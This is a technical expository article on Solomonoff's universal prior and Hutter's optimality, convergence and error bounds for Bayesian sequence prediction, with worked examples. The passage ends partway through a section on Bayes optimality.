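# Optimality in universal sequence prediction and in reinforcement learning

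## What is universal sequence prediction?

Universal sequence prediction is the study of forecasting rules that must work for any pattern a computer program could produce, even though the pattern isn't known in advance. A predictor sees the first symbols of a sequence, assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, sees the actual one, and repeats. Ray Solomonoff proposed the central construction, which averages the forecasts of all computable hypotheses and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. Marcus Hutter later extended the guarantees for this average to many kinds of loss and to learners that act.

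Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, treats every problem of inductive inference as one of continuing a string. Predicting tomorrow's weather means continuing the weather record, and predicting tomorrow's share price means continuing the chart of past prices. Encoding problems this way may be clumsy, but it reduces them to a single mathematical problem.

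### Sources and mixtures

The *source*, written $\mu$, is the unknown probability distribution that generates the sequence. For a finite string $x$, $\mu(x)$ is the probability that the sequence starts with $x$. The probability that symbol $a$ follows $x$, the *conditional probability*, comes from a division:

$$\mu(a \mid x) = \frac{\mu(xa)}{\mu(x)}.$$

The symbols need not be independent, and the source may be deterministic, meaning that it puts all its probability on one sequence, such as the binary digits of $\pi$.

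The *informed predictor* is given the true distribution $\mu$ and uses it to minimize expected loss. Other predictors are measured against it because none can have a lower expected loss. If each wrong guess adds a loss of 1, the informed predictor chooses the most probable next symbol. Other loss functions can change the choice. In an example of Hutter's, sunglasses give a loss of 0 in sun and 1.0 in rain, while an umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 in sun and 0.3 in rain. If the probability of rain is $r$, the expected loss is $r$ with sunglasses and $0.1 + 0.2r$ with an umbrella. The umbrella is therefore the better choice whenever $r$ exceeds 1/8, even if sun is more likely. This is a prediction problem because the choice affects the loss but not the sequence, which here is the weather.

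A predictor without knowledge of $\mu$ can start from a *candidate class* $\mathcal{C}$, a finite or countable list of distributions that might be the source. It gives each candidate $\nu$ a positive weight $w_\nu$, with the weights adding up to one, and forecasts from the weighted average

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{C}} w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

This average is the *Bayes mixture*. The weight $w_\nu$ can be read as the initial degree of belief in $\nu$. No separate learning mechanism is needed, because the division that gives $\xi(a \mid x)$ also reweights the candidates. After each symbol, this reweighting multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

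In an example with three coins, the probabilities of producing a 1 are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, each coin has a weight of one third, and the first four symbols are 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Symbols seen | Weight of the 1/4 coin | Weight of the 1/2 coin | Weight of the 3/4 coin | Mixture's probability that a 1 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.583 |
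| 11 | 0.071 | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| 110 | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.575 |
| 1101 | 0.065 | 0.348 | 0.587 | 0.630 |

If the 3/4 coin is the source, the informed predictor gives 0.75 every time, and the mixture's prediction has moved about halfway from 0.5 to 0.75 after four symbols. The single 0 lowers the mixture's prediction, but not back to 0.5. No coin's weight ever reaches zero, because every coin can produce both symbols. A deterministic candidate, which predicts a single sequence with certainty, loses all its weight the first time it is wrong.

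### The Solomonoff prior

A mixture over three coins cannot learn to predict the digits of $\pi$, because it can only learn what its class contains. The obvious fix is to enlarge the class until it would be surprising if the source were missing. If the class is infinite, its members cannot all have the same positive weight, so we have to choose how to weight them.

Solomonoff's theory bases the weights on description length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal machine (a computer that can imitate any other), called the *reference machine*. A string of a million zeros has a very small $K$. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a $K$ close to a million, because a program much shorter than the record is very unlikely to exist for it. For a distribution $\nu$, $K(\nu)$ is the length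 of the shortest program that computes $\nu(x)$ when given $x$, or that approximates it in the sense explained below.

The programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. This guarantees that the numbers $2^{-K(\nu)}$ sum to at most one over all candidates, so they can serve as weights. A fair coin has a fairly large weight. A coin whose bias takes a hundred arbitrary decimal digits to specify needs about 330 more bits, so its weight is smaller by a factor of about $10^{100}$. Hypotheses with long programs stay in the mixture, but they have little influence on its predictions until a great deal of evidence favors them.

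The class itself takes some care. The standard choice admits every *lower semicomputable* function of the right kind, which means every one that a program can approach from below through a series of guesses that never decrease. The program need not reveal how close its current guess is. This looks like an odd relaxation of "computable", but it has two advantages: a machine can list all members of the class, and the mixture over the class is itself a member. The class of computable distributions lacks the second property, as Hutter notes. The *Solomonoff prior*, in its first form, is the mixture over this whole class:

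$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

The second form mentions no hypotheses at all. It uses a *monotone* machine, which reads its input tape in one direction only and writes its output in one direction only, so that it can never take back a symbol. Fill the input tape of a universal monotone machine with the results of fair coin tosses, and let $M(x)$ be the probability that the output starts with $x$. A given program $p$ of length $|p|$ turns up at the start of the tape with probability $2^{-|p|}$, and therefore

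$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over the minimal programs for $x$: those that make the machine print $x$, possibly with more after it, while no shorter beginning of the same program does so. If 010 and 11011 were the only such programs for some string, its probability would be $1/8 + 1/32$, or about 0.16. Short programs dominate the sum without anyone having put in a preference for simplicity by hand.

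The two forms agree because a universal machine's input consists of a code for some machine $T$ followed by the input for $T$. When the input is random, the first coin tosses pick a machine, with a probability that halves for every bit of the code, and the remaining tosses serve as that machine's input. Leonid Levin proved that every lower semicomputable candidate is the output distribution of some monotone machine on random input, so picking a machine at random amounts to picking a hypothesis at random. Older texts claimed only that the two forms stay within constant factors of each other. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved the stronger result that, apart from the value at the empty string, the set of priors given by all universal machines is exactly the set of mixtures given by all admissible choices of weights.

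The random input need not come from a fair coin. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, showed that any computable distribution that gives no single infinite sequence positive probability yields the same family of priors, if one varies the universal machine to suit. Writers often defend $M$ by the principle of indifference, arguing that it treats all programs of equal length alike. That defence looks weaker if a biased coin does equally well.

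$M$ is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, ever, and their share of the probability goes to neither continuation, so that $M(x) \ge M(x0) + M(x1)$ where an ordinary distribution would have equality. A function with this defect is a *semimeasure*. The defect is unavoidable for $M$, since among the programs of a universal machine are some that run another program until $n$ symbols are out and then stop; Wood and colleagues used these to show that the missing fraction after $n$ symbols is always at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. *Normalisation* repairs the defect by sharing the missing part out in proportion. If after $x$ the symbol 0 has probability 0.6 and the symbol 1 has 0.3, with 0.1 missing, the normalised values are 2/3 and 1/3. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) gives the general rule, which starts from $M_{\text{norm}} = 1$ for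 the empty string and proceeds symbol by symbol:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa) = M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{\sum_b M(xb)}.$$

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) concludes that $M_{\text{norm}}$ predicts just as well as $M$, because normalisation never lowers a value. However, $M_{\text{norm}}$, unlike $M$, is not lower semicomputable.

### Dominance

Nearly everything good about $M$ as a predictor follows from one inequality. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states it in this form: for every lower semicomputable semimeasure $\nu$ and every string $x$,

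$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

This property is called *dominance*. For each candidate, $M$ gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the candidate gives it, however long the string is. Any Bayes mixture has the same property over its own class, with $w_\nu$ as the fraction. For example, the 3/4 coin gives the string 1101 a probability of about 0.105. Dominance guarantees that the three-coin mixture gives it at least a third of that, or about 0.035, and the mixture's actual probability is about 0.060. The guaranteed fraction would still be one third after a million tosses.

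The inequality is easier to appreciate in logarithms:

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \nu(x) + K(\nu).$$

The quantity $-\log_2 \nu(x)$ measures in bits how surprising the data $x$ are under $\nu$. If a 100-bit program describes the source, the total surprise under $M$ exceeds that of the informed predictor by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is. Because this excess is bounded, $M$ cannot keep predicting much worse than the informed predictor forever, and later theorems quantify this. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) restates a version of the bound for machines, which replaces $K(\nu)$ with the length of the code for a machine and $\nu$ with that machine's output distribution.

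Dominance does not require the full construction of $M$. Wood and colleagues found lower semicomputable semimeasures that dominate every candidate but are not the Solomonoff prior of any universal machine. Their example takes a dominant semimeasure and resets the probability of the first symbol to exactly one half for 0 and one half for 1. These probabilities sum to one, whereas under any Solomonoff prior they sum to less than one. The usual convergence proof also works for this altered prior. Wood and colleagues left open whether the extra structure of $M$ helps with prediction.

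What dominance cannot do is protect against a source outside the class, and the size of the constant depends on the reference machine.

### How the theory came about

In 1956 Solomonoff attended the Dartmouth summer conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) reports an exchange there between Solomonoff and John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy held that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine compute a desired output. Solomonoff replied that predicting the rest of a sequence from its start did not seem to fit this description. McCarthy wondered whether, if a machine were found to produce the start and then continue, its further output might be a reasonable forecast. The discussion stopped there, but McCarthy's reply is close to the theory that Solomonoff later developed.

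Solomonoff's 1960 report proposed a probability of $2^{-n}$ for a sequence whose shortest description has $n$ binary digits. But there are $2^n$ binary strings of length $n$, so these weights add up to one for each length and to infinity over all lengths. He corrected this with an extra factor that shrinks with length. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he set out four models of induction, one of which assigns probabilities through the inputs of a universal machine, and admitted that few of the results were rigorous. In Part II, he applied the models to concrete cases. For tosses of a biased coin, the result was Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a further success the probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ trials (Solomonoff, *Abstracts of Selected Publications*).

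Andrei Kolmogorov, a Russian mathematician, independently reached the same notion of complexity in 1963 and 1964 through questions about information and randomness. Solomonoff had been mainly interested in the prior, and complexity was a by-product of that work. His papers drew little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968, when the name "Kolmogorov complexity" was already becoming established.

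Levin supplied the mathematics that the 1964 papers lacked. His 1970 version, published in a survey with Alexander Zvonkin, used monotone machines, which remove the infinite sums, and semimeasures. Levin proved that $M$ dominates the class of these semimeasures. In 1978 Solomonoff used this dominance to prove that, for any computable source, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities have a finite sum over an infinite sequence. Gács and Vitányi illustrate the result with a sequence whose even-numbered digits are those of $\pi$ and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The forecasts approach certainty at the even places and one half at the odd ones.

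Solomonoff accepted Levin's framework except for the semimeasure. He wanted proper probabilities, and for decades he argued for normalisation against Levin and the logician Robert Solovay. In about 1992 Solovay proved that any normalisation must distort the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than a constant factor. Solomonoff replied in 2008 that if the source is computable, the expected total of the missing probability over all steps is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, so the distortion fades on sequences that a computable source produces. The dispute matters for the algorithmic side of the theory but hardly at all for the quality of the forecasts.

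The 1978 theorem concerns probabilities, but a forecaster usually cares about mistakes or money. From about 2000 on, Hutter addressed this by comparing how many errors a universal predictor and the informed predictor make, first for binary sequences and then for any finite alphabet. He later extended the comparison to any bounded loss of the kind in the umbrella example.

### What "optimal" may mean

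For pure prediction, it is nearly true that $M$ is the best possible predictor in every respect except the computation it requires, although some of its optimality properties are weaker than their names suggest. The claim is false for a learner whose actions change what it will see next. Whether $M$ is optimal also depends heavily on which property "optimal" refers to.

A predictor may be optimal because it makes hardly more errors, or incurs hardly more loss, than the informed predictor. It may be optimal in the limit, meaning that its probabilities converge to those of the source as the sequence grows. It is *Pareto optimal* if no other predictor does at least as well on every source in the class and strictly better on at least one. It is *Bayes optimal* if it has the best expected result averaged over the sources, weighted by its own prior. Finally, a predictor may be optimal in its use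 of resources, making its forecasts with as little time and memory as the task allows. $M$ is not optimal in this sense, because no program computes it. Its forecast $M(xa)/M(x)$ is a ratio of two numbers that a program can only approach from below, so an approximation of the ratio may be too high or too low, with no sign of which.

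## How many errors does a universal predictor make?

A predictor based on a Bayes mixture makes only finitely many errors on a deterministic source. On a random source it makes more errors than the informed predictor, but the excess grows at most with the square root of the informed predictor's error count. Both results follow from dominance. The bounds depend only on that count and the weight $w_\mu$ of the source in the mixture, which is $2^{-K(\mu)}$ for the Solomonoff prior. The proof first shows that the mixture's probabilities approach those of the source, then bounds the number of errors the remaining differences can cause.

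### From dominance to convergence

Write $x_{<t}$ for the symbols before step $t$. The *relative entropy* at step $t$ compares the two forecasts of the next symbol:

$$d_t = \sum_a \mu(a\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}{\xi(a\mid x_{<t})}.$$

It is zero if the forecasts agree and positive otherwise. The probability of a whole string is the product of its conditional probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio $\mu/\xi$ for the string is the sum of the logarithms for the single steps. Let $\mathbf{E}$ stand for the average over the sequences that the source generates. The expected total relative entropy over $n$ steps is then

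$$D_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{E}[d_t] = \mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

By dominance, the ratio $\mu/\xi$ never exceeds $1/w_\mu$, so the average of its logarithm cannot exceed $\ln(1/w_\mu)$.

Relative entropy in turn limits more familiar distances. Let $s_t$ be the squared distance $\sum_a(\mu(a\mid x_{<t})-\xi(a\mid x_{<t}))^2$, and let $S_n$ be its expected total. A standard inequality gives $s_t \le d_t$ at every step. Hutter states the convergence theorem as

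$$S_n \le V_n \le D_n \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $V_n$ is half the expected total of the squared absolute distance (for two symbols, $V_n = S_n$). Under the Solomonoff prior the right-hand side is $K(\mu)\ln 2$. It does not contain $n$, which yields Solomonoff's 1978 result that the expected squared errors have a finite sum, and this is only possible if they shrink to zero.

In the earlier example with three coins, the source has a weight of one third, so the budget for the whole infinite future is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. On the run 1, 1, 0, 1, the five forecasts in the table have squared distances from the truth that add up to 0.29. (Another run may use more, since the theorem limits the average over runs.)

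The theorem also limits how often the forecasts can be bad. If the mixture's probability for some symbol is off by more than $\varepsilon$, that step adds more than $\varepsilon^2$ to the total whose expectation the theorem bounds by $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. The expected number of such steps is therefore at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)/\varepsilon^2$. If there are two symbols and the mixture's probabilities sum to one, both probabilities are off by the same amount, which halves the limit. In this case, for a source with weight $2^{-20}$, $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ is 13.86 and the forecasts are off by more than 0.1 at no more than 693 steps on average.

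An average could still hide rare runs with far more bad steps. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, rule this out with a bound on the *Hellinger distance* $h_t = \sum_a(\sqrt{\xi(a\mid x_{<t})}-\sqrt{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})})^2$, which is also at most $d_t$. For any $c > 0$,

$$\mathbf{P}\left[\sum_t h_t \ge \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}+c\right] \le e^{-c/2}.$$

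The proof introduces an auxiliary distribution $R$ whose conditional probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{\mu\,\xi}$. Scaling them so that they sum to one means dividing by a number that is at most $e^{-h_t/2}$. Multiplying over $n$ steps and using dominance once more gives

$$R(x_{1:n}) \ge \mu(x_{1:n})\,\sqrt{w_\mu}\;e^{\frac12\sum_t h_t}.$$

The values of $R$ over all strings of length $n$ sum to one, so the average of $e^{\frac12\sum_t h_t}$ under the source is at most $1/\sqrt{w_\mu}$. Markov's inequality then gives the stated bound. If $w_\mu = 2^{-20}$, the probability that $\sum_t h_t$ exceeds 23.86 is at most 0.7%.

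The difference between two probabilities can converge to zero without their ratio converging to one. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter proves that the ratio $\xi/\mu$ tends to one, with probability one, for the symbols that actually occur, but it can diverge for the others. In his example, two candidates give a 1 at step $t$ the probabilities $\frac12 t^{-3}$ and $\frac12 t^{-2}$, and the first is the source. The source produces zeros forever with probability about 0.45. On that sequence, the mixture overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows in proportion to $t$, although the true and predicted probabilities both go to zero. The theorem is therefore less useful for estimating the relative odds of very rare events than for being roughly right about common ones.

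### From probabilities to errors

Suppose now that every wrong guess counts as one error, so each predictor guesses the most probable symbol under its own distribution, $\mu$ or $\xi$. Let $E_n^{\mu}$ and $E_n^{\xi}$ be their expected numbers of errors in the first $n$ guesses.

The guesses need not converge even though the probabilities do. If the source gives two symbols a probability of exactly one half each, arbitrarily small errors in $\xi$ can keep changing the mixture's guess forever. These disagreements don't increase the expected number of errors, because either guess is wrong half the time. A disagreement adds substantially to the expected errors only when one symbol is clearly more likely under the source, and then the mixture's probabilities must be clearly wrong.

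Suppose the informed predictor chooses $m$ and the mixture chooses $s$, and let $g$ be the source's probability of $m$ minus that of $s$. At this step, the mixture's expected errors exceed the informed predictor's by $g$. The mixture chooses $s$ only if it gives $s$ at least as much probability as $m$. Under that condition, the squared distance from the true probabilities is smallest when the mixture gives both symbols the average of their true probabilities, so each is off by $g/2$. The step therefore uses at least $g^2/2$ of the squared-distance budget.

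A gap of 0.4 thus costs at least 0.08, while a gap of 0.04 may cost as little as 0.0008. Ten small gaps add as many errors as one large gap and use a tenth of the budget, so the worst case consists of many disagreements that hardly matter individually. If $Q$ of them share the budget $S$ equally, each has a gap of $\sqrt{2S/Q}$ and together they add $\sqrt{2QS}$ errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an unequal division cannot add more. (Hutter reaches the same expression by a different route, optimizing a constant in a linear inequality.)

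This leaves the number of disagreements, whose expected value is $Q_n$. When two predictors guess differently, at least one of them is wrong, and hence $Q_n \le E_n^{\xi}+E_n^{\mu}$. Putting this into $\sqrt{2Q_nS_n}$ and solving for $E_n^{\xi}$ gives the error bound in Hutter's form:

$$0 \le E_n^{\xi}-E_n^{\mu} \le \sqrt{2Q_nS_n} \le \sqrt{2(E_n^{\xi}+E_n^{\mu})S_n} \le S_n+\sqrt{4E_n^{\mu}S_n+S_n^2} \le 2S_n+2\sqrt{E_n^{\mu}S_n}.$$

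Since $S_n$ never exceeds $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, the excess grows at most as fast as the square root of $E_n^{\mu}$. The universal predictor therefore makes finitely many errors if the informed predictor does, and otherwise the ratio of the two counts tends to one. A predictor that does not look ahead cannot do much better than the universal one, because it has at least as many expected errors as the informed predictor and therefore at least $E_n^{\xi}-2\sqrt{E_n^{\xi}S_n}$.

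### Two sources of weight $2^{-20}$

The first example is a deterministic binary source with a weight of $2^{-20}$, such as one that a 20-bit program computes. With $E_n^{\mu}=0$, the general bound is $2\ln 2^{20}\approx 27.7$, so it allows at most 27 errors. A direct argument gives a tighter bound. The mixture predicts the wrong symbol only if it gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so each error at least halves the probability that the mixture gives to the true sequence so far. That probability starts at no more than one and, by dominance, never falls below $2^{-20}$, so there can be at most 20 errors, however long the sequence is.

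With about a million equally weighted deterministic candidates, a universal predictor follows the majority of those that remain. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most about twenty errors before only one is left.

The second source is a coin that shows heads with probability 0.7, again with a weight of $2^{-20}$, tossed 10,000 times. The informed predictor always says heads and is wrong about 3,000 times. The general bound allows

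$$13.86+\sqrt{4\times 3000\times 13.86+13.86^2} \approx 422$$

extra errors, and the simpler last form of the bound allows 436. That is an increase of about 14% on the informed predictor's count.

Here too, counting directly gives a much smaller bound. The universal predictor makes extra errors in expectation only when it predicts tails, which requires it to give tails at least as much probability as heads. The squared distance is then at least $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$, so in expectation this happens at most $13.86/0.08 \approx 173$ times. Each such guess is wrong with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, which adds 0.4 expected errors, for a total of at most about 69. This bound holds for any number of tosses, while the general bound rises to about 4,090 after a million.

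The loss occurs in one step of the proof, where the general bound replaces $Q_n$ by the total number of errors of both predictors. This allows for disagreements at more than 6,000 tosses instead of 173. With $Q_n = 173$, the expression $\sqrt{2Q_nS_n}$ gives 69, the same as the direct count. The replacement is necessary because the bound uses only the source's weight and $E_n^{\mu}$, and a very different source could have the same two numbers. An example is a coin with a bias of 0.533, tossed about 6,420 times, on which the mixture gives both sides one half and breaks every tie the wrong way. The informed predictor again makes about 3,000 errors and the squared distances add up to 13.86, but the excess is 422.

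A universal predictor makes at most $2\ln(1/w_\mu)/g$ extra errors on a coin whose two sides differ in probability by $g$, and never more than $g$ per toss. The two calculations converge as the coin approaches fairness.

| Probability of heads | Informed predictor's errors in 10,000 tosses | Extra errors allowed by the general bound | Extra errors allowed by the direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 250 | 35 |
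| 0.7 | 3,000 | 422 | 69 |
| 0.55 | 4,500 | 514 | 277 |
| 0.525 | 4,750 | 527 | 500 |

The square root is therefore a worst case, and a source that always has a clear favorite causes only a bounded excess. The worst case does occur, since Hutter constructs classes in which no predictor avoids it. The direct count also has a version that holds for nearly every run. For the 0.7 coin, the Hellinger bound of Hutter and Muchnik implies that, with probability above 99%, the universal predictor predicts tails fewer than 600 times, however long the run.

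### Other losses

The same reasoning extends to decisions with unequal stakes, like the choice between umbrella and sunglasses. Let the loss at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let $L_n^{\mu}$ and $L_n^{\xi}$ be the expected total losses of the two predictors, each of which minimizes expected loss under its own distribution. The general loss bound is

$$0 \le L_n^{\xi}-L_n^{\mu} \le D_n+\sqrt{4L_n^{\mu}D_n+D_n^2} \le 2D_n+2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}D_n}.$$

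The loss bound has the same form as the error bound, with relative entropy in place of squared distance. The replacement is necessary because a small error in the probabilities can change the decision when the possible losses are very unequal. Hutter shows the need for it with a small counterexample that amounts to an unneeded precaution. An accident causes a loss of 1 without the precaution and none with it, while taking the precaution when no accident happens causes a loss of 0.1. The true source never produces an accident, another candidate gives an accident a probability of 0.2, and each has a weight of one half, so the mixture gives an accident a probability of 0.1. Under the mixture, the expected loss is 0.1 without the precaution and 0.09 with it, so the universal predictor takes the precaution and loses 0.1. The squared distance is only 0.02, and putting it in the error bound would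 allow a loss of at most 0.04.

In the umbrella example, suppose it rains each day with probability 0.4, independently of other days. The informed predictor always carries the umbrella and loses 0.18 a day on average, or 1,800 over 10,000 days. If the source has weight $2^{-20}$, the universal predictor loses at most 330 more over the same period, so its average daily loss is at most 0.213.

Neri Merhav and Meir Feder had earlier proved a general bound of $\sqrt{2nD_n}$, which depends on the number of steps and not on the informed predictor's loss. In the umbrella example, the bound is 527. Hutter finds that his own bound is tighter on long sequences if the informed predictor's average loss is below one half. Theirs is never better by more than a factor of $\sqrt2$ and an additive constant. The difference is greatest for easy problems. If the informed predictor's total loss is finite, Hutter's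 bound stays finite while theirs grows without limit.

Hutter also applies the loss bound to repeated betting. If the informed bettor's average profit stays above some positive amount, the universal bettor eventually makes a profit too, after a time proportional to the relative entropy between source and mixture. For example, suppose the informed bettor earns on average a tenth of the range between the worst and best result of a round. With a weight of $2^{-20}$, Merhav and Feder's bound then implies that the universal bettor's expected profit is positive after about 2,800 rounds.

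### Totals and single steps

All these bounds limit the universal predictor's total loss over the whole sequence, but they don't determine when the losses occur. Suppose a source prints a million zeros and then only ones. After a few hundred zeros the mixture gives the next zero a probability close to one, and at step 1,000,001 it is wrong. This source has a short program, so the mixture makes few errors in total, but it could not have foreseen this error from its earlier successes. At any single step the extra probability of an error is at most $\sqrt{2s_t}$, but a predictor that does not know the source cannot compute $s_t$, so it cannot use this bound.

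Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) adds a lower bound. On a sequence that follows a computable pattern, the Solomonoff prior gives the wrong symbol at step $t$ a probability of at least $2^{-K(t)}$, up to a constant factor. One hypothesis in the prior is that the pattern holds until step $t$ and breaks there. A program for this hypothesis has to encode $t$ and the pattern, and the pattern is the same for all $t$. The hypothesis therefore has a weight of about $2^{-K(t)}$ times a constant, and it fits all the data before step $t$.

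Most numbers near $2^{1000}$ take about a thousand bits or more to describe, but $2^{1000}$ itself takes very few, so a break at exactly that step has a vastly higher probability than a break at a typical step nearby. The forecasts are much worse at steps with a simple description than at the steps around them, so they do not improve smoothly.

The resulting rate is slower than any computable function of $t$ with a finite sum. If $f$ is such a function, for instance $1/t^2$, one can build a code that describes each $t$ in about $-\log_2 f(t)$ bits. Then $K(t)$ is no larger than that, up to a constant, and $2^{-K(t)}$ is at least a constant multiple of $f(t)$. So no computable function with a finite sum can serve as a guaranteed upper bound on the wrong-symbol probabilities. This is consistent with the convergence theorem, because the numbers $2^{-K(t)}$ sum to at most one. The rate is "worse"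 only in a relative sense, since the probability of the wrong symbol still goes to zero and the limit on the number of errors still holds.

An easy proof of this lower bound uses the probability that $M$ loses to programs that stop printing, so the slowness may be an artifact of using a semimeasure. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* conjectures that similar lower bounds hold for the normalised prior, but leaves the question open. For computable sequences, the argument from broken patterns appears to confirm the conjecture, because it does not rely on the missing probability and normalisation never lowers a conditional probability.

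### Convergence on individual random sequences

The convergence theorem holds with probability one, so the sequences on which the forecasts fail to converge have total probability zero under the source. Such sequences can still exist. For example, a fair coin could land tails forever, and $M$ would then predict tails with growing confidence instead of giving it probability one half. Since every individual infinite sequence has probability zero under a fair coin, the theorem does not guarantee convergence on any particular one. Ideally, a guarantee would cover every sequence that looks typical of the source.

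Per Martin-Löf's definition of randomness makes "typical" precise. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* with respect to $\mu$ if it passes every effective statistical test, such as having the right long-run frequencies. Levin found an equivalent condition in terms of the Solomonoff prior: there must be a constant $c$ such that

$$M(\omega_{1:n}) \le c\,\mu(\omega_{1:n}) \quad\text{for all } n,$$

where $\omega_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ symbols of the sequence $\omega$. In other words, no computable regularity allows $M$ to give the sequence ever more probability than the source does. An endless run of tails fails the condition for a fair coin, since its probability under the coin halves with every toss while its probability under $M$ stays above a positive constant.

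A universal semimeasure can fail to converge on a random sequence, even though the random sequences together have probability one and can be defined using $M$ itself. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity presented convergence on all random sequences as a theorem. Hutter (2003) asked in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* whether this was true. Hutter and Muchnik then proved that there exist a universal semimeasure (a lower semicomputable one that dominates all others), a computable source and a sequence that is random for this source, such that the semimeasure's probability for the symbols that occur does not converge to the source's.

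The proof uses a fair coin as the source and builds the random sequence $\alpha$ from a universal semimeasure $M$. Step $n$ appends a 0 unless $M$ gives the string extended by 0 a probability above $2^{-n}$, in which case it appends a 1. This keeps $M(\alpha_{1:n})$ at or below $2^{-n}$, the coin's probability for the same string, so $\alpha$ meets Levin's condition with $c=1$. The proof then constructs another semimeasure, $\nu$, which predicts 0 with certainty wherever $\alpha$ continues with 01, and gives the string up to that point at least half the probability that $M$ does. An equal mixture of $M$ and $\nu$ is still universal. If $M$ gives 0 a probability near one half at these places, as it should, the mixture gives it about two thirds or more. Since 01 occurs infinitely often in a random sequence, the mixture's predictions then never converge to one half. So either $M$ or the mixture,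 or both, must fail on $\alpha$.

The argument does not show which of them fails, and it does not rule out a universal machine whose predictor converges on every random sequence. Such a machine would have given a reason to prefer one reference machine to another. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, ruled this out for mixtures. They proved that for every universal mixture, whatever its weights, there is a sequence random for the fair coin on which the mixture's probability for the symbols that occur does not converge to one half.

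A weaker version of their result, about the probabilities of both symbols together, has a short proof. It uses the same sequence $\alpha$ and a candidate that copies $M$ along $\alpha$, except that it gives no probability to a 1 wherever $\alpha$ has a 0. This candidate is lower semicomputable, so it is in the mixture, and it never loses weight on $\alpha$ because its forecasts of the actual symbols equal $M$'s. At every 0 in $\alpha$ it leaves a fixed share of probability unassigned, so $M$'s forecasts for the two symbols add up to less than one by at least a fixed amount and cannot both approach one half. The full theorem has a harder proof, which shows that if the mixture did converge on $\alpha$, one could encode long initial stretches of $\alpha$ in fewer bits than a random sequence permits.

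Neither result covers universal semimeasures that are not mixtures, and Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether one of those converges on all random sequences. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to any computable source that satisfies a boundedness condition. He regards this as further evidence against the idea that Solomonoff's predictor is a gold standard for learning.

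This result seems to matter little for error counts. The exceptional sequences have probability zero, so they contribute nothing to the expected totals, and every bound derived above still holds. They are also very special. $\alpha$ can be computed with an oracle for the *halting problem* (the question of which programs eventually stop), and Miyabe proved that every universal semimeasure converges on sequences that remain random even relative to such an oracle. The result refutes only the stronger claim that $M$ can predict, in the limit, every sequence that passes all effective tests.

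Hutter and Muchnik construct two other predictors that satisfy the stronger claim, converging on every random sequence. The first is a mixture over all computable probability distributions and is itself incomputable. The second is a lower semicomputable mixture over a restricted class of semimeasures and is not universal. For the first predictor, the bound on the total Hellinger distance grows exponentially with how far the sequence departs from typical behavior and doubly exponentially with the complexity of the source, whereas the bound for $M$ grows only in proportion to that complexity. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* lists the second predictor's rate of convergence as unknown.

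## Which optimality properties can one predictor have at once?

A predictor that minimizes expected loss under a Bayes mixture is Bayes optimal, has sublinear regret and is Pareto optimal for every loss function of the umbrella kind. Its error bound is also close to the best possible for any predictor. These properties differ greatly in strength. Pareto optimality excludes almost no predictors when the candidate class is large. The list also omits one standard criterion, the lowest worst-case regret.

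### Bayes optimality

Let $L_n(\nu,\Lambda)$ be the expected total loss of a predictor $\Lambda$ over $n$ steps if $\nu$ is the source. Since the mixture is a weighted average of the candidates, the loss expected under the mixture is the same weighted average of the losses:

$$L_n(\xi,\Lambda)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,L_n(\nu,\Lambda).$$

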